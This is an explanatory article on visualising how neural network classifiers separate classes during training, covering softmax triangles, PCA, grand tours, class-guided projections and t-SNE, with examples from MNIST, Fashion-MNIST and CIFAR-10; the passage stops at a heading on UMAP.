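# Visualising how neural networks separate classes across a whole dataset during training

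## What does it mean to view a whole dataset inside a neural network?

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. It processes each input in stages called layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the final layer's output indicates the right class for most of the examples. During training, the lists of numbers for examples of different classes, which may start out similar, move apart.

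Whole-dataset visualisation is a family of methods for watching a neural network learn to separate classes. Each example in a dataset becomes one dot on a plot, usually coloured by its true class. The researcher redraws the plot at successive stages of training to see which classes the network still confuses and when it stopped confusing the others.

### How a layer turns an input into a vector

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, which is the layer's representation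 of the input. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels by 28 and enters the network as 784 brightness values. These pass through four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,000 units each, then an output layer of ten units, one per digit. One image therefore produces four vectors of 1,000 numbers and one of ten. Each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so if two images have the same vector at one layer, they have the same vector at every later layer. This is a good reason to care about the distances between these vectors.

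Plots of the last stages of a network can show three different things, and it matters which. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, here a vector of 1,000 numbers. From it the output layer computes ten weighted sums, the logits, which are raw class scores of any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are positive and sum to one. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

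Information is lost at each of these steps. Ten weighted sums cannot preserve everything in 1,000 activations, so two kinds of handwritten 7 may be separate in the penultimate layer but coincide in the logits. Softmax removes more information, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and large leads of different sizes give almost the same probabilities. If one of three classes leads the other two by 10, its probability is 0.9999, and increasing the lead to 20 raises that by less than one part in ten thousand. Examples far apart in a plot of logits can therefore overlap in a plot of softmax outputs. However, the softmax axes are easier to interpret, since each one is the network's confidence in one class.

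### Training, epochs and checkpoints

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a small batch of examples, a loss function scores its errors, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a softmax classifier, the usual loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Rauber and colleagues trained their digit network on 60,000 images in batches of 16, so each epoch adjusted the weights 3,750 times.

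A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. To study training afterwards, a researcher loads each checkpoint, runs the same examples through it with learning switched off, and records the activations. Because the examples stay the same, any change in an example's vector comes from the weights. A change in its position on the plot may also come from the plotting method, which is a recurring problem with some methods. The examples can come from the training set or from a test set that the network never learned from.

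### One table, three kinds of point

The recorded activations form an array indexed by example, unit and checkpoint. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way, with epochs as the checkpoints. For 2,000 examples, one layer of 1,000 units and 100 checkpoints, the array holds 200 million numbers. A plot shows a slice of this array, reduced to two or three dimensions, and the choice of slice determines what each dot represents.

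| One dot stands for | Its coordinates before squeezing | How many, in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one example at one checkpoint | the activations of every unit for that example | 1,000 |
| one unit at one checkpoint | that unit's activations for every example | 2,000 |
| the whole network at one checkpoint | every unit's activations for every example, end to end | 2,000,000 |

Most plots in this field use dots of the first kind. When dots are units, two dots lie close together if the units respond similarly to the same examples. Units from layers of different widths can share a plot because each unit has one coordinate per example, whatever its layer. Gigante and colleagues plotted 192 units from three layers this way, over 300 epochs.

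If each dot in a plot represents a whole network at one stage of training, the training run appears as a path. Rauber and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Erhan and others, that joined a network's output activations for an entire dataset into one vector at each stage. Outputs suit this purpose better than hidden units because output unit 3 stands for class 3 in every network trained on the same classes, while hidden unit 3 has no particular counterpart in a network that started from different random weights.

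### Class separation and the softmax triangle

Class separation is how far apart the representations of different classes are, relative to the spread within each class. Two classes whose centres are ten units apart are well separated if each has a spread of one unit, but hardly separated at all if the spread is twenty. Multiplying every activation by a hundred does not change the separation, because the distances and the spreads grow by the same factor.

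A classifier with three classes is the simplest to picture, because its softmax outputs can be drawn on paper without losing any information. The three probabilities sum to one, so only two can vary freely, and the possible outputs fill a flat triangle. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the outputs that assign all the probability to one class. Every other output is an average of the three corners, weighted by the probabilities. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) lies seven tenths of the way from the side opposite the first corner to that corner.

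Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship. Before training, the weights are small and random, so the three logits are nearly equal for every image and every dot sits near the centre at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The dots move outwards as the network learns. An image confidently classified as a ship ends up at the ship corner. If the network rules out ship but can't tell cat from dog, the output is close to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the midpoint of the cat–dog edge. Images stay in the interior only if all three classes remain plausible to the network. Each dot is coloured by the image's true class, so a confident mistake appears as a dot of the wrong colour in a corner.

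Lines from the centre of the triangle to the midpoints of its edges divide it into three decision regions, one for each class. A tiny movement across one of these lines changes a dot's predicted class but hardly changes the picture. A dot can also move a long way within one region, as the probability of its predicted class rises from just over half to nearly 1, without affecting accuracy.

With ten classes, the same construction has ten corners in nine dimensions, and an untrained network's dots lie near the point where every probability is 0.1. A flat drawing can't show the whole shape. Plotting the axes two at a time would take 45 plots for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand.

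Hidden layers can partly separate the classes even before training, whereas softmax outputs start as a featureless blob. When Rauber and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of an untrained digit network, on average about 84% of a dot's six nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with 89% in a plot of the raw pixels. The random weights preserved much of the separation in the images, so some of the separation visible in a trained network was already in the data.

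### Three image collections, and what an average loss hides

Much of the evidence comes from three public collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of the ten handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of ten types of clothing and footwear, including sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, including cats, dogs, ships and aeroplanes. The collections differ in difficulty. Rauber and colleagues tried two network designs, and the better one correctly classified 99.6% of MNIST test images and 79.2% of those in CIFAR-10. None of the three has been a serious challenge for years, but they remain useful because an ordinary computer can train a network on them many times over, and because giving each class its own colour takes ten colours, about as many as a reader can keep track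 of.

People who train networks normally watch the loss curve, which plots the average loss over all examples against time. But networks that behave very differently can have the same average loss. A network that has learned eight of ten equally common classes perfectly, and spreads its probability evenly over all ten for examples of the other two, has an average loss of 0.46. So does a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.63 on every example.

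*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020), a study of animated linear projections, describes something close to the first case in an MNIST classifier. The loss curve went almost flat around epochs 14 and 21, then dropped again each time. Separate curves for each class showed that this happened because the network had learned eight of the digits early, but began to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21.

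This example only partly supports the case for plots, since ten per-class loss curves were enough to solve the puzzle. Li and colleagues concede this, but reply that one has to know in advance to look for a difference between classes. A plot of every example requires less foresight, and it can also show groups that nobody has labelled. In its survey of earlier work, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) mentions plots that use thumbnails of the images instead of dots, where a reader may notice that the single class "pepper" consists of red and green peppers.

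Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a language model's smooth average loss curve also hides detail, because it combines many sudden gains, each on a different subset of the data and at a different time. They tested the idea on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit the model had to predict, but did not reveal the skill of carrying a digit. Groups that reflected carrying appeared only when they also split each example's change in loss between checkpoints along separate directions of movement in the weights. So the loss on even a single example can combine several things learned at different times.

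### Where the methods came from

Researchers were drawing the insides of networks by the end of the 1980s, though their pictures did not always show the data. In *Neural Network Visualization*, Wejchert and Tesauro drew the weights of small networks as they changed during training from random values towards a solution, but did not show any of the examples.

An early study of hidden activations is *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990), in which the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in simple two- and three-word sentences. He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden vector for every word, more than 27,000 in total. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 distinct words and drew a tree that grouped words with similar averages. Verbs fell on one branch and nouns on another, with animate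 nouns separate from inanimate ones, although the input codes contained no information about these categories. In a footnote, Elman passes on a warning that still applies: averaging could produce such clusters even in a network that had learned nothing, because words of the same category occur in similar contexts and the hidden vector depends on context. He proposes checking the individual occurrences of each word.

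A year later, Elman (1991) used principal component analysis in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, citing his own 1989 work for the method. It rotates the axes of the space so that the first follows the direction in which the data vary most, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. He used it because his hidden vectors had 70 dimensions and the features of interest might not correspond to single units. Along the second component, the paths of two sentences that differed in whether the main subject was "boy" or "boys" stayed apart through an intervening clause, then met once the network had received the main verb. These plots showed how a trained network processed a handful of sentences, but not how the network changed during training.

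In a more direct precursor, Włodzisław Duch plotted every training example at several points during training. In *Coloring black boxes*, Duch (2003) objected that accuracy and mean error are global measures. If one network makes ten mistakes with near certainty and another makes ten by narrow margins, their error counts are the same. He assigned each class to a corner of a regular polygon and projected the network's outputs into the polygon.

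Duch's main case used 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, each described by 13 measurements. After the first epoch, all the outputs were close to 0.5, which put every wine near the centre of the triangle. Duch then compared the best and worst of 20 training runs. After ten iterations, the best made 5 errors and the worst made 71. The plot of the worst run showed that one variety had separated well, while the other two were still clustered together near the middle. After 30 iterations, he showed two networks that made no errors on the training data and had nearly all their dots in the corners, but one did much worse on new wines, so clear separation in a plot of the training data did not guarantee a good classifier.

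Unlike softmax outputs, each output in Duch's triangle could take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the others, so the three outputs filled a cube, which the projection flattened into a hexagon around the triangle. An example that activated all three outputs landed on the same central spot as one that activated none. Larger polygons have a similar fault even with softmax outputs. If ten classes are arranged around a ring, an example split evenly between two opposite classes falls in the middle, on top of examples about which the network has learned nothing. *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks* (Duch, 2004) extended the approach from outputs to hidden layers.

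Systematic studies came in the following decade. In an article published in January 2017, Rauber and colleagues found that machine-learning papers had already included projections of hidden activations, mostly to illustrate that a method worked. They believed their article was the first detailed analysis of what such projections can reveal about a classifier. In a survey of the field that same year, Alsallakh and colleagues described assessing how separable the classes are at different layers or training iterations as a typical use of projection.

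## How do linear projections show classes separating as a network trains?

The softmax outputs of a ten-class network occupy nine dimensions, and a hidden layer may have hundreds, but a screen has only two. A linear projection is the simplest way to reduce the data to two dimensions, where each screen coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the original coordinates. For studying training, the most important property is that the weights are fixed. A researcher can use the same weights for every checkpoint, so a dot moves only if the network's response to that example has changed.

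### A projection as a table of weights

The recorded activations form a matrix X with n rows, one per example, and D columns, one per unit. A projection to the plane is a second matrix, A, with D rows and two columns, and the plotted positions are the rows of Y = XA. In *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization*, Lee, Cook and colleagues (2021) require the two columns of A to have length one and be perpendicular to each other, so AᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a projection is called orthogonal. Like a shadow that falls straight onto a wall, it never increases the distance between two points.

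The softmax triangle for cats, dogs and ships is an orthogonal projection with these weights:

| Class | Horizontal weight | Vertical weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| dog | −0.71 | 0.41 |
| ship | 0 | −0.82 |

An output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) therefore lands about 0.35 to the right of the centre and 0.29 above it. This projection preserves all the information in the output, but with ten classes any choice of A loses some, so the choice affects what the plot shows.

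### Why principal components help little with softmax outputs

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Elman used on his hidden vectors, computes A from the data. It first centres each column of X by subtracting the column's mean. The covariance matrix is then C = XᵀX/n, and the variance of the data along a unit vector a is aᵀCa. The first two principal components are the eigenvectors of C with the two largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

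PCA works well when the data vary much more in some directions than in others, which isn't true of the softmax outputs of a good classifier. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes and gives every example probability 1 for its correct class. Then the covariance matrix is C = I/10 − J/100, where J is a matrix filled with ones. The variance along (1, 1, …, 1) is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one, and the variance along every direction perpendicular to that is 1/10. Nine principal components therefore have equal variance. PCA will return two of them, which together hold two ninths of the variance, but any other pair would hold the same amount.

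A real network's mistakes make some principal components of its softmax activations capture more variance than others, but only slightly. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger object that the first two components are not substantially better than the third. They add that if some classes are more common than others, PCA favours the directions with more examples, which may not help either. They grant that PCA plots are interpretable and stay consistent from epoch to epoch.

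### The grand tour

If no single view deserves priority, one can show a great many of them in a smooth sequence. Daniel Asimov, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, worked out how. Asimov (1983), in *The Grand Tour*, defined a grand tour as a sequence of planes that comes arbitrarily close to every possible plane if it runs for long enough. The first of his methods goes like this for ten dimensions:

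1. List every pair of axes. Ten axes make 45 pairs. Give each pair its own speed of rotation.
2. At time t, turn the data within the plane of each pair, one pair after another, by an angle θ equal to that pair's speed times t. For axes i and j, xᵢ becomes xᵢ cos θ − xⱼ sin θ, and xⱼ becomes xᵢ sin θ + xⱼ cos θ.
3. Plot the first two coordinates of the result and ignore the other eight.
4. Advance t by a small step and repeat.

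The rotation speeds must have no whole-number relation, or the animation would eventually loop and miss some views. Asimov suggests using the square roots of the prime numbers. He proves in an appendix that 2D − 3 rotations are enough for D dimensions, so ten dimensions need 17 rotations instead of 45. A larger time step covers the space of views faster but makes the dots harder to follow. In the more common modern version, described by Lee and colleagues, the program picks target planes at random and moves between them. It takes the shortest route, which also stops the picture from spinning in place.

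A person who watches a tour for a few minutes sees only a sample of the possible views, and can expect to notice only what shows up from many angles. Asimov measured the difference between two planes by the larger of the two angles that fix their relative position, and calculated how many planes it takes, at a minimum, to have one within 10 degrees of any view. It takes at least 66 in three dimensions and 3,258 in four. In nine dimensions, the number that ten-class softmax outputs occupy, his formula gives roughly 300 billion, which would take more than 150 years to show at 60 views a second. Coming within 30 degrees takes a little over 100,000 planes, or about half an hour. Asimov had modest expectations of what people would make of a tour, and wrote that four-dimensional data already presented a major challenge.

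### Moving the projection by hand

A viewer who knows which classes to look at can adjust the projection directly instead of waiting for the tour. Each row of A is a point on the screen. For softmax outputs, it is where an example's dot lands if the network gives the corresponding class a probability of 1. Li and colleagues draw these points as handles that the user can drag. If the handles are h₁ to h₁₀ and the probabilities are p₁ to p₁₀, the dot sits at p₁h₁ + … + p₁₀h₁₀.

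With the weights in the table above, the cat handle is at (0.71, 0.41) and the dog handle is at (−0.71, 0.41). An image the network rates 50% cat and 50% dog lands at (0, 0.41), midway between them. An image rated 80% cat and 20% dog lands a fifth of the way from the cat handle to the dog handle. When only two classes are involved, a reader can estimate the network's confidence by measuring where the image lies between their handles.

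Dragging a handle changes one row of A. The program then has to make the columns perpendicular and unit length again, which shifts the other handles a little. Unit length means that the squares of the weights in each column must add up to one, and the three handles in the table already reach that total. If a ten-class network had those three handles, the other seven would all have to sit at (0, 0). An image that the network confidently assigns to one of those seven classes would then land at the centre of the triangle, in the same place as an image split evenly between cat, dog and ship. Colouring the dots by true class resolves most such cases, and hiding the other seven classes also helps.

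A hidden layer has one handle per unit instead of one per class. There may be hundreds of handles, and none has a name.

### What Li and colleagues saw

Li and colleagues trained a small network on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 99 epochs. The networks had similar designs, combining convolutional layers (which compute weighted sums over small regions of the image), max-pooling layers (which keep the largest value in a region) and fully connected layers, and ending in a softmax. Throughout training, the researchers saved the activations for a subset of the training and test images. A viewer can rotate the projection at a fixed epoch, or keep the projection fixed and step through the epochs.

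In the MNIST network, most dots move straight from the centre of the softmax space to the corner of their true class, and all the classes have settled by about epoch 50. The network learns the digits 1 and 7 late, at epochs 14 and 21. The projection makes this obvious without a loss curve for each digit, because nearly a whole class of dots moves from one epoch to the next while the other classes hardly move. This demonstration on a small network does not establish a general law, and different starting weights might delay other digits, or none.

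The Fashion-MNIST views show which classes the network confuses and whether it confuses two or three at once. When the handles for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots are set in a triangle, most dots late in training lie along the edge between sandals and sneakers or the edge between sneakers and ankle boots. Few lie between sandals and ankle boots, and the middle is nearly empty, so the network has usually narrowed the choice to two classes. At epochs 5 and 10, some dots were near the centre because the network was still confusing all three. For pullovers, coats and shirts, dots fill the inside of the triangle even at the end of training, and many images remain plausible members of all three classes.

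*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) provides some independent support for the pattern. It includes an error table for a much deeper network on the same collection, with 1,000 test images per class. That network mixed up sandals and sneakers 23 times, sneakers and ankle boots 51 times, and sandals and ankle boots only 7 times. Each pairing of pullovers, coats and shirts produced about 100 errors. An error table counts only the top-scoring class for each image, so unlike the triangle, it can't distinguish an image split 40–35–25 among three classes from one split 55–45–0.

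In CIFAR-10, the network mainly confuses cats with dogs and aeroplanes with ships, though the pattern is less clear because it gets many more images wrong. The difference between training and test images is clearer. Most training images converge on the corner of their class, whereas test images keep oscillating, and at epoch 99 the colours are visibly more mixed in the test plot. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted its training images in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Comparing training and test accuracy would also have revealed the overfitting, but the plots show in addition that the network's outputs for particular test images were still changing long after the training images had settled.

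The last demonstration keeps the network fixed and changes the images. It alters the pixels of 89 images of the digit 8 step by step until the network classifies every one as a 0. At each step, the fast gradient sign method calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would push the network towards the wrong answer, then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction. In the softmax view, the 89 dots move from the 8 corner to the 0 corner. Some pass through the middle of the space around step 25, and these images tend to be noisier.

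In the logits, the altered 8s don't join the real 0s. They stop close to the boundary between the two decision regions and form a separate flat sheet. Softmax hides this because once one logit is well above the others, increasing its lead barely changes the probabilities. The 89 images, all of one digit, aren't enough to show whether a detector for altered images could use this gap.

### When should the picture change?

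Li and colleagues plotted the same MNIST epochs with t-SNE and UMAP, the two best-known neighbour embeddings, which are nonlinear layouts designed to keep near neighbours close together. In these plots, it is hard to see the network suddenly learn digit 1. Li and colleagues explain this with a principle from *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014), an earlier paper that shares an author, Scheidegger, with theirs.

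That paper treats a visualisation as a function from data to pictures. Important changes in the data should produce noticeable changes in the picture, and noticeable changes in the picture should correspond to important changes in the data. A plot jumbles the data if an important change doesn't show clearly, and it misleads if a conspicuous change in the picture corresponds to nothing important. In one of the paper's examples, adding a few arrows to a network causes a common layout program to rearrange the entire drawing, even though the new arrows leave the ordering of the nodes unchanged. Li and colleagues call the principle data-visual correspondence, and want the two changes to match in size as well.

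A linear projection does well by this standard because, if one example's vector changes by δ, its dot moves by Aᵀδ and no other dot moves. In t-SNE and UMAP, the position of each dot depends on the entire dataset. Between epochs 13 and 14, the network's outputs changed mainly for the 1s, but everything moved in the t-SNE and UMAP plots. After epoch 30 the network had begun to stabilise, yet their plots for epochs 30, 31 and 32 looked quite different from one another. t-SNE also separated the three kinds of footwear even though the network was confusing them. UMAP kept the three together but did not show the difference between the early three-way confusion and the later two-way ones.

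Some of this evidence is weak. The comparison rests on looking at the plots, with no measurements or tests on readers. Li and colleagues admit that a badly chosen setting may explain the t-SNE result for footwear, and that a careful look at the UMAP plot does reveal the change in the 1s, which turn from a cluster into a kind of tentacle at epoch 14. The example also suits linear methods unusually well, because each softmax axis corresponds to a class. A linear projection can also fail the principle, since a dot stays still when its representation moves at right angles to the screen, however far it moves. The tour addresses this by showing the data from other angles, where the movement is visible.

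Li and colleagues concede that neighbour embeddings such as t-SNE and UMAP have more freedom in placing the points than linear projections and generally make better use of two dimensions. They would consider one when the aim is to find clusters and the distances between them matter less. In an example from the survey by Lee and colleagues, a t-SNE plot of ten-dimensional data showed six round, well-separated clusters. A tour of the same data showed two large clusters far from the rest, which included three tiny clusters almost touching. The tour showed sizes and distances more accurately, but Lee and colleagues point out that someone who had watched only the tour might have missed that there were six clusters.

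### Following the data from one layer to the next

The same kind of animation can follow the data through the layers of a network at a single checkpoint, but moving each point in a straight line from its old position to its new one can mislead the viewer, even in two dimensions. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer that multiplies both activations by −1. A point that starts at x ends at −x, and after a fraction t of the time it is at (1 − 2t)x, so every point is at the origin halfway through. The viewer sees all the classes collapse into one spot and emerge on the other side, although the layer only rotated the data by 180 degrees and left the distances between examples unchanged.

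The remedy is the singular value decomposition, which factors any weight matrix W into three simple operations, W = UΣVᵀ. Multiplying the data by U rotates it (possibly with a reflection), Σ stretches or shrinks it along each axis by factors called singular values, and Vᵀ rotates it again. A grand tour rotates the data anyway, so x and xU are equivalent views, as are xUΣVᵀ and xUΣ. The animation can therefore go from xU to xUΣ, showing only the stretching. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.2, the cloud of data points triples in length along one axis, keeps its length along the second and shrinks to a fifth along the third. A layer that maps 1,000 activations to 10 logits has at most ten nonzero singular values, so it flattens the cloud completely in at least 990 directions.

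Convolutional layers are also linear, and Li and colleagues aligned them by writing each one out as an explicit matrix. This brute-force approach becomes computationally demanding in wide networks. For this part, they cut the data to 500 images and 50 epochs. In the Fashion-MNIST network, they traced the separation of footwear from all other clothing back from the softmax to layer 5.

The method is based on a judgement that rotations matter less than stretching and the nonlinear steps. This is right for distances between classes, which a rotation doesn't change. It is less obviously right for what the network does next, because max(0, z) acts on each unit separately. Which activations it sets to zero depends on how the cloud lies relative to the axes, and a rotation changes that. For branching networks, the technique can display each branch, but Li and colleagues left the problem of combining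 them to later work.

### What a single view proves

An orthogonal projection onto two dimensions can shrink the distance between two examples but never increase it. In a D-dimensional layer, the squared distance between two representations is the sum of their squared differences along any D perpendicular axes, and the projection keeps only two of those differences. Classes that are separated in the plot are therefore also separated in the layer. For example, if every sandal in the plot is at least 3 units from every sneaker, they are also at least 3 units apart in the layer.

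Classes that overlap in a projection may still be separate in the full space. For example, the points (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 100) coincide in a plot of their first two coordinates. Hoyt and Owen trained a linear classifier on the layer 18 activations of their CIFAR-10 network. It classified essentially all the training images correctly, so flat boundaries could separate the classes at that layer. Yet the point clouds for layer 18 still overlapped heavily in a view chosen to contrast cars and trucks.

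This asymmetry matters in a wide layer because random views usually keep little of each distance. A random rotation favours none of the D coordinates, so each holds on average 1/D of the squared distance between two points, and the two shown on the screen together hold 2/D. A view therefore keeps on average a fifth of the squared distance in 10 dimensions, but only 1/256 in a layer of 512 units.

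A projection can hide the separation between classes because it can shrink the distance between them without shrinking the spread within each class. If both shrank equally, enlarging the plot would fix this. Suppose two classes are round clouds whose centres are 10 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They hardly overlap along the line through their centres. Any projection still shows each cloud with a standard deviation of 1, but the distance between the centres is typically multiplied by the square root of the share just given. The centres appear about 4.5 units apart when the data has 10 dimensions, so the viewer sees two clusters, but only about 0.6 apart when it has 512, so the viewer sees one blob. Lee and colleagues describe a related effect, known since the 1980s, in which most views of almost any data come to look like a bell-shaped heap near the centre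 as the number of dimensions grows.

Running a grand tour for longer doesn't help with a wide hidden layer. In D dimensions, the chance that a random two-dimensional view keeps at least half of a given squared distance is (1/2)^((D − 2)/2). For 10 dimensions that is 1 in 16, so a tour soon passes through such a view. For 512 dimensions it is about 1 in 6 × 10⁷⁶. The grand tour therefore works on a softmax layer with ten classes, but someone has to choose the views for a wide hidden layer.

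### Choosing views by class

A computer can search for informative views. Cook, Buja and colleagues (1995), in *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit*, combined the tour with a method that scores each view and adjusts the projection to raise the score. The score might measure, for example, holes in the cloud of points or the separation of labelled groups. The animation then moves toward high-scoring views, and Lee and colleagues use the term guided tour only for this. The search can get stuck on a view that scores higher than similar views but is not the best overall. Asimov had already suggested starting searches from many points along a grand tour.

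Hoyt and Owen use the term more loosely, for a tour through preselected views, which they choose using the class labels. For each class k, they take only that class's representations, subtract the class mean and compute the first principal component, a unit vector θₖ. Because θₖ and −θₖ are both valid first principal components, they choose the sign that places the class further along the axis than the average of all the data. Ten classes give ten vectors, regardless of the layer's width. Plotting Xθⱼ against Xθₖ gives a view chosen for classes j and k.

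The two axes of such a plot are generally not perpendicular, so distances in it can exceed the true ones, by a factor of up to √2 when the axes are nearly parallel. Hoyt and Owen therefore replace θₖ with its component perpendicular to θⱼ in their animations, so that plotted distances never exceed the true ones. One of their tours of CIFAR-10 moves smoothly through four such views: plane and truck, car and truck, car and ship, and plane and ship.

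They applied this to two finished networks, a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on Fashion-MNIST, and compared layers rather than epochs. The method could also be used on a series of checkpoints. In the later layers, each class forms a comet shape whose tail points back towards a common core. In the early layers of the VGG network, the car and truck axes are nearly parallel. At layer 30 trucks still score positively on the car axis, but by layer 46 they score negatively, so the layers in between seem to have turned two similar classes into opposites. Planes and ships stay near zero on both axes throughout.

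Hoyt and Owen also tried random views within the space that the ten class vectors span. These were much better than random views of the whole layer, and the comets were visible, but it was hard to tell how they lay in relation to each other. The planned views made this easier and showed details that the random ones had obscured. For instance, bags in the Fashion-MNIST network form two comets that point in opposite directions, even though all bags had the same label in training. When Hoyt and Owen looked at the images, they found that one comet contained bags with a handle standing well clear of the body, and the other contained a mixture of clutches and satchels.

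One weakness of θₖ is that it is defined as the direction in which a class spreads out, without reference to the other classes. It separates classes in these networks because the comets happen to stretch away from the core. In neural collapse, the late-training state in which each class shrinks towards its mean, a class would have no long direction and θₖ would be close to arbitrary. The direction from the overall mean to the class mean, which Hoyt and Owen mention as an alternative, would still work. In a wide layer, any view chosen using labels may also show some separation by chance.

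Ordinary PCA can also separate classes better in hidden layers than in softmax outputs if one computes it from only the classes being compared. When Hoyt and Owen computed principal components from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the four kinds of vehicle overlapped a good deal. Components computed from the vehicles alone separated them into long ellipsoids in the later layers. This approach requires a new analysis for every group of classes one wants to compare.

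Tour software has improved a good deal since 2020. *dtour* (2026) describes a browser-based program that combines preselected views, dragging by hand and a grand tour in one display. On a laptop, it draws 5 million points at 60 frames a second and 20 million at 25. Its demonstrations use clothing images, cells and scientific abstracts. None follows a network through training, but the program accepts a time series of views and could take one view per checkpoint.

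In one demonstration, *dtour* uses linear views to check a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains. Cells of one type formed a single cluster in every view of the principal components but two distant clusters in UMAP, and blood cells formed an island in UMAP with no comparable gap in the linear views. *dtour* attributes any structure that appears only in UMAP to UMAP itself. This conclusion is too strong, because the tour moved through pairs of the first eight components, and a gap along a direction that mixes several of them could stay hidden in every view. Linear views are more reliable for confirming a gap than for ruling one out, because a gap that appears in an orthogonal view is certainly in the data.

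## What do t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve, and what do they distort?

A gap between classes in a t-SNE or UMAP plot does not guarantee a gap between them in the layer. Both methods position the dots without fixed weights, moving them until examples that are near neighbours in the layer are also near each other on the screen. This lets them spread out ten classes that would overlap in a linear view. t-SNE is the most common choice for such plots. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found that 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many of these papers drew conclusions from features of the plots that the methods do not preserve.

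### How t-SNE places the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It converts the distances in both the layer and the plot into probabilities, then moves the dots in the plot until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

1. For each example i, t-SNE gives every other example j a probability of being its neighbour. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between their representations, then p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over all examples except i. Suppose there are three other examples, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ is 1. Their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.
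2. The width σᵢ decides how far the neighbourhood reaches. The user sets it indirectly through the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Formally, it is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities in bits. Probability spread evenly over 30 examples has a perplexity of 30, and the three probabilities above have a perplexity of 1.7. The program finds the σᵢ that gives every example the chosen perplexity.
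3. The program averages the two directions, Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of examples. These values sum to one over all ordered pairs.
4. In the plot, dots at positions yᵢ and yⱼ have closeness 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). Dividing by the sum of this quantity over all pairs gives Qᵢⱼ.
5. Gradient descent moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ).

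The formula in step 4 comes from Student's t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly with distance than the bell curve in step 1. This compensates for the lack of room in a plane, where at most three points can be equally far from one another, compared with 1,001 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. If we ignore the normalising sums and set σᵢ = 1, the two formulas give the same closeness when distances of 1, 2 and 3 in the layer become 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4 in the plot. Near neighbours therefore move slightly closer together, and distant points move much further apart.

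The divergence also penalises the two kinds of error unequally. Drawing close neighbours far apart adds a large penalty, because each term is weighted by Pᵢⱼ. Drawing unrelated examples close together adds little directly, but it uses up some of the total closeness, which is fixed at one, and so leaves less for true neighbours. The gradient therefore pulls two dots together when Pᵢⱼ exceeds Qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart when it is smaller. Most programs begin with a phase called early exaggeration, multiplying every Pᵢⱼ by a constant so that the pulls dominate and clusters gather before they spread out.

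### How UMAP places the dots

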